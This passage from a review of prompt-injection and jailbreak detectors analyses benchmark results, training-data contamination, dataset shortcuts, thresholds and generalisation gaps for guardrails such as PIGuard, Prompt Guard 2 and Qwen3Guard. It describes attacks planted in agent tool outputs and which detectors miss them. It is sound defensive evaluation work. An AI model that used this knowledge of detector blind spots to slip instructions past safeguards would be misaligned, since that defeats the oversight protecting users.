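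Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled each output as injected if it differed from its clean version and harmless if it didn't. Searching each output for the attack's text had failed because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output. The search therefore labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless, and a detector that correctly flagged that attack would have appeared to raise a false alarm.

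The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu took 62 from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and placed them in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs. For BIPIA, Liu used 1,200 harmless documents and 2,435 injected ones.

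Liu also tested two general language models as judges. Each judge received the user's request and the tool output, and had to say whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The training data of one judge, Llama 3.1, ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so that judge can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks.

These are the detection rates at an FPR of 1% for six of the detectors and both judges:

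| Detector or judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

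PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. A threshold strict enough to avoid those false alarms lets nearly every attack through.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of detectors and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. It is 1 if the benchmarks agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. The fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo agree on 53 and disagree on 52, which gives a correlation of 0.01. Without PIGuard, the correlation would still be only about 0.12, as calculated from Liu's results. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks is not much higher, at 0.28. With so few detectors, none of these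 figures rules out a moderate relationship, but they give a buyer no reason to expect a detector that ranks high on BIPIA to rank high elsewhere.

Part of the disagreement comes from what BIPIA counts as an attack. Some of its injections ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. A developer who built a detector to stop theft or sabotage might not regard these injections as attacks.

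### PIGuard and the BIPIA training half

PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, half of them harmless and half injected. *InjecGuard* (Li and Xiaogeng Liu, 2024), the paper that introduced the detector under its earlier name, lists both halves in an appendix. (Zhuowen Liu wrote the 2026 study.) But people who relied on PIGuard's BIPIA score did not always take the training data into account. Mozilla.ai, for example, concluded from BIPIA's e-mail and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

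BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. To audit PIGuard, Liu searched its training data for the first 80 characters of each attack string, ignoring spacing and capitalization. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in BIPIA's training half, and none from the test half. PIGuard's 95.1% detection rate comes from test-half attacks only. With both halves included, the rate was 97.9%, so memorization of particular attack strings accounts for very little of the score.

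That counts in PIGuard's favour. Training on one half of a dataset and testing on the other is standard practice in machine learning, and it is meant to stop a model from scoring well by memorising the test examples. An operator whose traffic resembled BIPIA's documents could treat 95.1% as a fair forecast of PIGuard's performance.

The training and test halves come from one generator, which inserts the same kinds of attack into the same kinds of document, so the score is in-distribution, meaning that the test items come from the same source as the training items. Liu also found 31% of BIPIA's clean e-mails and 22% of its clean code examples in PIGuard's training data, and the study describes no filter that removed them from the test. PIGuard had probably already learned to classify some of the test's clean documents as harmless.

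Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, an open language model, on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the items used in training and 6.5 on the rest. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, but the comparisons were imperfect because the benchmark paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance, and the one paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. The experiments involve reasoning problems, not injections, but they show that training on half of a benchmark can greatly raise scores on the other half without a similar gain beyond the benchmark, even when the two halves share no items.

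PIGuard's developers can therefore fairly report the score, provided that readers know the model trained on BIPIA data. The score becomes misleading in a ranking against detectors that never trained on BIPIA, because PIGuard has the kind of advantage that Gate may have had over its competitors. A stricter split that keeps all of BIPIA out of training would remove that advantage.

Training on BIPIA did not guarantee a top score, either. In Li and Liu's test, the detector caught only 68.3% of BIPIA's attacks. Zhuowen Liu measured 92.6% at the default threshold and found that the old and new versions of the detector return identical scores. The two tests probably used different selections of BIPIA items, but the study doesn't discuss the difference. The 24-point gap is a reason to be cautious about both figures.

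### Attacks seen before, in a new setting

InjecAgent's attacks complicate the pattern so far, in which PIGuard does well wherever its training data overlaps with the test. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but they appear in short prompts that each pair an attack with a generic task sentence. Half of these prompts are under about 180 characters long, whereas the BIPIA inputs in the same training data are whole e-mails, tables and code answers, typically around 700 characters long.

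In τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. Training on an attack's exact words gave no measurable help once the surrounding text changed. The comparison is a good one because every injected output has the same layout and only the attack string differs. However, the sample is small, with nine attacks that were new to PIGuard, appearing in roughly 90 of the 584 outputs (estimated from the published rates). The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so training on the strings could still have helped by several points.

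Horizon-Labs is the opposite case. Its developer published the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five sources that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo attack template or InjecAgent instruction. Horizon-Labs still came first on both agent benchmarks, with 82.2% and 100.0%, and flagged less than 1% of the harmless tool outputs at its default threshold. Its training data included structured tool outputs with planted instructions, the same form of input as the tests.

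Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs decides where a detector works. For PIGuard the evidence is fairly strong, since the same training data includes one set of attacks in full documents and another as bare prompts, and only the first went with a high score. As a general rule it is less secure:

- Sheltron also trained on agent inputs, yet it caught 95.2% of attacks on τ-bench and 20.1% on AgentDojo.
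- Prismor trained on short prompts and caught 72.2% on AgentDojo. Liu's explanation is that AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much as direct injections do, so here the wording of the attack seems to have mattered more than the text around it.
- Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no agent data, but both versions caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark.

These detectors also differ in size, age, base model and maximum input length. A cleaner test, which Liu did not run, would train two copies of one model on the same attacks, presented to one as short prompts and to the other inside tool outputs.

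A smaller experiment supports the idea that form matters, at least for false alarms. AgentDojo's outputs label each piece of data with a field name. When Liu deleted the field names and left the data, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. But PIGuard did not get much better at separating attacks from ordinary outputs, since its detection rate at an FPR of 1% was still only 3.0%.

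### From false alarms to failed tasks

An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a task, and one false alarm can stop it. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a confirmation, and PIGuard gives it the maximum score of 1.00.

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. If each output had the same chance *f* of a false alarm, independently of the others, a task with *n* outputs would be blocked with probability

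1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

AgentDojo has 339 outputs over 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. PIGuard flags 29.5% of the outputs. If those flags were independent, about 71% of tasks would have at least one flagged output (1 − 0.705^3.5). The measured figure is 59.8%.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked if errors were independent (calculated) | Tasks blocked (measured) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
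| First Prompt Guard | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |

Measured rates tend to be lower because false alarms cluster. A detector that wrongly flags one kind of calendar entry may flag three of them in a single task, which blocks that task only once. Tasks also vary in length, which lowers the average a little. Clustering differs between detectors, so the FPR alone doesn't determine how many tasks a detector blocks. The first Prompt Guard flags more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks 15 fewer tasks out of 97.

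The formula also shows how strictly an operator has to limit false positives. An FPR of 1%, the level Liu uses to compare detectors, would block about 3.5% of tasks like these. If an agent made 20 calls per task, the same rate would block about 18% of its tasks.

Detectors that raise many false alarms on one agent benchmark tend to do so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67. False alarm rates are therefore far more predictable than detection rates, provided the operator measures them on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, for example, flags only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless outputs.

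These measurements didn't involve running an agent, so it is an assumption that tasks would be blocked. Some agents could carry on without the confirmation that a password had changed, while others would stop and ask a person, which takes longer but still allows the task to be completed.

### How far Liu's results carry

Liu set each detector's 1% threshold on the same outputs used to score it, and did so separately for each benchmark. Both choices raise the detectors' scores, yet PIGuard still reached only 2.1% on AgentDojo. They also make the AgentDojo figures sensitive to the one or two highest-scoring harmless outputs, which determine the threshold. The set has 585 harmless outputs, but the counts imply that these are 195 outputs repeated once for each of three attack templates, since an output that no attack touches stays the same in every run. One false alarm among the 195 is an FPR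 of 0.5%, and two are just over 1%. For the Llama judge, the 95% interval around its 55.3% runs from 26.6% to 75.2%, and it may be too narrow because Liu's method treats the repeated outputs as separate observations. Small differences between detectors on AgentDojo are therefore meaningless, but the gap between PIGuard and Horizon-Labs is far too large to arise this way.

All the attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks. An attacker who could study a particular detector and adjust the wording would get more attacks past it, so Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds. The agents' surroundings are simulated, and real web pages and files are messier than AgentDojo's records. On τ-bench, Liu chose both the attacks and where to plant them, and a different place, such as customer reviews, might have favoured other detectors.

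The evidence linking training data to scores comes from only two detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, because no others publish enough to audit. Wolf Defender did well on both agent benchmarks, and its documentation reports an evaluation on attacks taken from AgentDojo. But its training data isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether contamination contributed to its 73.8% on AgentDojo.

The paper discloses that Liu worked alone and used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. With no co-author to catch it, a mistake in the code could have gone unnoticed. But the published results do reproduce the correlation of 0.01, and Liu has released the scores and the scripts that rebuild every test set, so other researchers can check the rest.

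## Learning the dataset instead of the attack

When hostile and harmless examples come from different sources, a detector can score close to 100% on prompts it has never seen without learning anything about attacks. This can happen even if an overlap audit finds no match between the training data and the test.

### Passing a test by recognising e-mails

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreaks from an online forum and 1,000 harmless emails from a company's archive. Every email has a subject line, and none of the jailbreaks do. The developer trains a detector on 800 of each and tests it on the other 400 items. A detector that learned only that a subject line means harmless would classify all 400 correctly.

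The company then puts the detector in front of an assistant that reads e-mail and answers questions from staff. The detector passes e-mails with planted instructions because they have subject lines, and flags ordinary chat questions because they don't. Despite its perfect test score, it detects 0% of the attacks in e-mails and has an FPR of 100% on chat. The subject line is a dataset shortcut, a feature that reveals which dataset an input came from and so lets the detector predict the label without detecting an attack.

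Biswas ran into a similar problem while working on *Confidently Wrong*, a single-author preprint. Biswas trained a detector on short standalone prompts and then tried it on documents, where it flagged nearly every harmless one. Biswas concluded that it was detecting the kind of text rather than injections, and stopped using it.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a detector's score depends on having trained on data from the same sources as the test. The workshop paper, by a single author at the security firm Zenity, uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them hostile. For the main test, Fomin merged two password-guessing sets, leaving 17 datasets. Six contain only hostile prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

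Mosscap, one of the hostile sets, is a real case much like the e-mail example. It consists of attempts to extract a password from an assistant. In Fomin's version, every attempt has the same system prompt and the label "hostile". A classifier could get every one right from the system prompt alone.

Fomin's detectors are linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin took 4,096 of these numbers at the end of the user's message and trained a logistic regression on them. It multiplies each activation *h* by a learned weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

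probability of attack = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

The usual way to evaluate such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every part contains prompts from nearly every dataset, so the probe has almost always trained on the sources it meets in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation removes that advantage:

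1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat with the next, until each has been left out once.
5. Calculate the accuracy on each dataset, and pool all the scores to calculate one AUC.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
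| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9, which the paper doesn't explain.) With the Llama probe, a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random hostile one 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO.

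The effect of leaving a dataset out of training varied widely. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of e-mails from the Enron archive after training on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when Fomin left Enron out. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav, a half-hostile dataset, but by only 1.2 points on SafeGuard, another mixed dataset. These comparisons are slightly rough because the two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of it.

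The probes also failed on different datasets. On InjecAgent, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none, although both had near-perfect AUCs under cross-validation. An operator therefore can't tell from a good cross-validation score which new source of attacks a probe will miss.

Fomin found that accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels. This comparison excluded BIPIA, which has both labels but is 95% hostile. The gap therefore can't come only from single-label datasets, where recognising the dataset gives away the answer.

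A more serious objection is that leaving out a dataset can also remove a type of attack from the training data, so the probe might fail because the attack is new to it, even if it never used a shortcut. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack at once, which helps to separate the two explanations. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 70.8% when the probe had trained on another jailbreak dataset and 69.8% when it had trained on none. For indirect injections, the figures were 62.3% and 61.6%. Training on similar attacks from other sources had hardly helped, which would be surprising if the probe had learned what those attacks have in common. But accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% without the rest of the category, so the probe had learned something about them that carried over between datasets.

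### Features that depend on a single dataset

Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. The information a shortcut requires is therefore easy to find in the activations, but this doesn't prove that the probes use it.

To look for signs of use, Fomin turned to sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as role-play. Fomin trained a probe on these features and recorded how each feature's weight changed as each dataset was left out. The retention of feature *j* is

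*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of (*w*ⱼ without dataset *i* / *w*ⱼ)

Retention is the share of its original weight that a feature keeps when the dataset it depends on most is left out of training. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on all 18 datasets. Leaving out any one of 17 datasets lowers the weight to 1.9, but leaving out the 18th lowers it to 0.1. The feature's retention is 0.1 / 2.0, or 0.05, so nearly all of its weight came from that one dataset. A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much to the feature. A negative retention means the feature changed from evidence of an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse.

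Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were also active at least 1.5 times as often on hostile prompts as on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only that ratio would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

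Judging features by retention can also mislabel useful ones as shortcuts. Mosscap accounts for six of the Llama shortcuts and nearly all of the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that correctly detected such attacks would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, so Fomin's rule would count it as a shortcut.

### Seven remedies, and the question of cause

Machine-learning researchers have standard methods for making a classifier depend less on where its data came from. Fomin tried seven, with moderate tuning:

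| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Training the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight in training | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Giving every category of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
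| Balancing hostile and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Switching off the 22 shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. The deletion is the most informative because it made things worse, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The deletion raised accuracy on a set of e-mail injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Fomin concludes that the activations that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack. This is plausible, because the format of tool output marks a prompt as coming from InjecAgent, and tool output is also where an agent would encounter that kind of attack.

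The gap is well established for these probes, but its cause is unknown, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts explain it. Switching off all the identified shortcuts on Llama changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information and compensate. But the AUC would also have barely changed if the shortcuts had never mattered much, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

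Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about cause in *False Sense of Security* because they changed the prompts and kept the same classifier. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on test items from the same datasets, and a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The probes did far worse on datasets they weren't trained on, and one Llama probe caught 29% of HarmBench prompts.

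They then had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical form of the originals, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%. Both versions had the same harmless content, so the difference must come from the wording. These tests cover plain harmful requests, so they don't settle what the probes learn about injections.

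### Who can run LODO, and what it leaves out

LODO requires retraining the detector for every dataset, so an outsider without the training data and code can't run it on a finished product. Fomin's gaps come from probes that Fomin trained, not from any guardrail on the market. Goehausen and Sousa built Gate, so they could run LODO on it as a diagnostic. Gate scored well below its average on one role-play benchmark compared with the others. Its headline results, however, come from ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

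Benchmark builders can apply part of the same idea when they split their data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt in the same split, and it scores unfamiliar domains and formats separately. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors trained on three public sources and tested on other sources.

LODO scores can still be too high. If two datasets were made the same way, leaving one out changes little, because the other is still in the training data. About a tenth of the prompts in Fomin's collection are harmless prompts copied exactly in another dataset, and Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap. Fomin also chose which layer of each model to read partly by its LODO accuracy, which probably raises the LODO scores a little. LODO also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

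### Released guardrails on the same prompts

Fomin also ran several released guardrails on the collection and compared two of them with the Llama probe at the same FPR. These are the detection rates, with the probe scored under LODO:

| Guardrail | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
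| Llama probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

The paper says in its list of contributions that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at matched FPRs, but these figures show the opposite. The probe does beat Llama Guard 3 on everything except harmful requests, which Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect.

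Fomin also credits the probe with covering attacks in tool outputs, arguing that neither guardrail accepts tool descriptions as input. But Liu's tests show that Prompt Guard 2 can screen tool outputs as plain text, so it was missing from this part of Fomin's test because of how Fomin formatted the prompts.

Two detectors built only for injections failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. deepset's detector caught nearly everything but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, with four differently worded instructions. Depending on the wording, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of harmless prompts.

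### Small classifiers that rival large guardrails

Zizzo and colleagues found a similar puzzle from another direction. Besides testing existing guardrails, they trained several small classifiers of their own on public jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They then ran everything on public datasets that they had kept out of training:

| Guardrail | Memory | Seconds per prompt | Detection rate | FPR (calculated) |
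| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest on single words | 0.4 GB | 0.01 | 39.6% | 0.02% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.4 GB | 0.02 | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 16.1 GB | 0.14 | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 16.3 GB | 0.95 | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 13.5 GB | 18.0 | 55.9% | 19% |

The DeBERTa classifier, built on a small language model, caught almost as many attacks as Granite Guardian, with about half the false alarms, and was 50 times faster. Outside its training sources, its detection rate fell from 96.3% to 91.0% and its FPR rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. The random forest, which looks only at which words a prompt contains, had an AUC of 0.99 on its training sources but caught fewer than half of the attacks from new ones.

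Zizzo and colleagues offer two readings and don't choose between them. Public datasets may already cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case a small classifier gives competitive protection and costs much less to run. Or large guardrails may handle new attacks better, with the public datasets too narrow to show it.

Fomin's results suggest that public data doesn't cover attacks well, because a probe trained on 16 datasets often didn't do well on the 17th. But Fomin's collection includes many injections, while Zizzo and colleagues tested mostly jailbreaks and harmful questions, which may be easier to cover.

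Their set of unseen attacks is also small and may not differ much from the training data. It has 376 hostile prompts, so the difference between DeBERTa and Granite Guardian is about 13 attacks. Two of its four sources are collections of jailbreaks that circulated online, and the training data includes another such collection. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates, but prompts of the same style would remain. The comparison is a good reason to require proof that a guardrail using more compute outperforms a lighter one, but it is much weaker evidence that the lighter one is enough.

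### Thresholds and confidence when the attacks change

A detector's threshold can depend on the dataset just as its features can. For Fomin's Llama probe under LODO, the best threshold was 0.01 on BIPIA and 0.73 on jayavibhav.

For each of three released detectors, Biswas set the threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on harmless standalone prompts, then tested the same threshold on other kinds of input. The "task changes" are instructions planted in BIPIA documents that redirect the model without asking for anything harmful.

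| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Task changes missed | Harmless documents flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

The FPR on harmless documents ranged from 2.7% to 39.7%, instead of the intended 1%. The miss rate also changed a lot, sometimes for the better. All three detectors missed far fewer jailbreaks than direct injections, which Biswas attributes to jailbreaks being close to what the detectors were built to catch.

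Resetting the threshold for documents didn't solve the problem. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the task changes. Their AUCs on this test were between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, so no threshold could have separated attacks from harmless documents well. A general language model used as a judge missed 80.5% of the task changes because its fixed threshold was too high. Its AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks at an acceptable false positive rate.

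The test has only 150 task changes, all planted at the end of texts from BIPIA. Half of the inputs with planted instructions are at most 19 tokens long, much shorter than a normal e-mail, so the exact rates may not apply to full documents. Prompt Guard 2 also performs poorly on BIPIA in Liu's separate test.

Biswas also examined whether operators can trust the scores as measures of confidence. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 turn out to be attacks. Calibration error is usually computed by grouping inputs by score and averaging the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks, weighted by group size. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, on documents with harmful planted instructions, the error was 0.062, which looks low. But only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document at zero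 would catch none of them and still have an error of 60 / 838, or about 0.072.

Biswas therefore calculated the error on the attacks alone, which came to 0.907. This figure exaggerates the calibration problem. A detector that scored every document at 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The 0.907 mainly shows that most of the attacks received very low scores.

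The attacks that the three detectors missed had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007. Biswas acknowledges that the low thresholds partly explain this. The larger Prompt Guard 2, for example, had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed must have scored below that. The scores still matter to an operator who plans to have a person review uncertain cases, because a reviewer who sees only inputs with middling scores would never see these attacks.

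## What a drop on new prompts proves

Outsiders often look for contamination by writing new prompts. If a guardrail scores high on public prompts and low on the new ones, they conclude that its developer trained it on the public ones. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = score on public prompts − score on new prompts

Anyone can measure this gap on a released guardrail without seeing its training data, which makes it more practical than an overlap audit or LODO. But the conclusion follows only if the new prompts differ from the public ones in nothing except being new. Several other differences can lower the second score, even for a guardrail that never trained on a public benchmark:

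- The new prompts may be harder, since people who want to expose a weakness tend to write difficult prompts.
- The new set may have a different mix of hostile and harmless prompts. Accuracy then changes even if the guardrail treats each kind exactly as before.
- The labels may be disputed. A guardrail passes a prompt that its own policy allows, and the tester counts a missed attack.
- The new prompts may test a task the guardrail wasn't built for.

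### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reported some very large gaps between scores on public and new prompts. The preprint, from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, covers ten guardrails and 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. The hostile public prompts are 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and 700 jailbreaks, most of them collected online in 2022 and 2023. Most of the harmless public prompts are everyday conversations. Of the 135 new hostile prompts, 75 present the request as academic research or company business.

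Each guardrail received each prompt once, and a program sorted its output into "refuse" or "allow". Young's main metric was plain accuracy. Qwen3Guard-8B came first overall with 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. Young takes this gap as a sign of possible contamination and of severe overfitting, meaning that the model learned peculiarities of the public prompts. In the preprint's limitations section, Young acknowledges that this method can't prove contamination.

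Young also tested whether the instruction template affected the results by running five of the guardrails on the whole set with seven templates each. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, from 48.6% to 69.3%, and its own template wasn't the best. Qwen3Guard's varied by only 1.0 point, or about 14 prompts. Even if all 14 were new prompts, its score on the new set would have moved by only 10 points, so the choice of template probably doesn't explain the gap. Young takes this stability as evidence that Qwen3Guard understands harm instead of matching patterns, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that it overfitted to the public prompts.

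Young gives a margin of error of ±8.2 points for a set of 145 prompts. That covers chance variation between prompts of the same kind, but not the author's choice of which kinds to write.

The preprint also has errors in its prompt counts. The rows of its dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, including 610 harmless ones, but the stated total for harmless prompts is 510. Another table also gives 510, which implies that the public set has about 800 hostile and 500 harmless prompts. The new set has 135 hostile and 10 harmless prompts.

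### Correcting for the mix

Hostile prompts make up 62% of the public set and 93% of the new one. A program that never flagged anything would get 38% of the public set right and 7% of the new set, a gap of 32 points caused entirely by the change in mix. A community version of Llama Guard in the study comes close to this behavior, catching 4.5% of hostile prompts. The table of gaps leaves it out, but Young's chart appears to show a drop of 31 points for it.

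With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the FPR and *p* for the share of hostile prompts,

accuracy = *pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

If the share of hostile prompts (*p*) rises and the guardrail's behaviour stays the same, accuracy changes by the rise in *p* times (*d* + *f* − 1). Llama Guard 3-8B caught 21.8% of all hostile prompts (*d*) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless ones (*f*). For that model, the rise in *p* alone would lower accuracy by 24 points, and Young reports a drop of 26.2. For Qwen3Guard, it would account for only 3 points of the 57-point drop.

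Comparing hostile prompts only removes the effect. Young doesn't publish that comparison, but the other figures narrow it down to a few points. Llama Guard 3-8B, for example, caught 204 of the 935 hostile prompts and classified 36 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Between 0 and 10 of those 36 were harmless, so it caught 26 to 36 of the 135 new hostile prompts. That leaves 168 to 178 of the 800 public ones. The last two columns of this table are calculated in the same way for all nine guardrails in Young's gap table, and the preprint does not contain them:

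| Guardrail | Gap reported (points) | Public hostile prompts caught (calculated) | New hostile prompts caught (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
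| Llama Guard 3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

(WildGuard's published figures disagree with each other by a few prompts, so its row is slightly rougher.)

The first five guardrails still do clearly worse on new hostile prompts, and Qwen3Guard's drop is at least 53 points. Llama Guard 3-8B's drop almost disappears. For the last four, chance could explain all or most of the remaining difference.

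Young recommends ranking guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite Guardian 3.2-5B as the best. It scored 56.2% on the public set and 49.7% on the new one, which is a small gap, but a coin toss would score about 50% on both and have no gap. Ranking by gap also puts it above Granite Guardian 3.3-8B, which is the better model. The 3.3 model caught roughly as many of the new hostile prompts and far more of the public ones, and it misclassified 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 34% for the 3.2 model.

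The 3.2 model's score may also reflect a problem with the test. Young reports that the model allowed only 12.5% of hostile prompts, yet classified just 49.9% of them correctly. The other 38% or so presumably produced no verdict that the sorting program could read. Young notes that this model and Nemotron sometimes wrote a chatty answer to the prompt instead of classifying it, but reports that this happened in 11.1% of the 3.2 model's responses, which leaves most of the missing verdicts unexplained.

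### Harder prompts and a different task

As Young describes them, the new prompts are harder by design. The public prompts are openly harmful requests, while the new ones put a similar aim in a plausible professional setting and avoid explicit words. Because the new prompts are less explicit as well as newer, the total scores can't separate the two effects.

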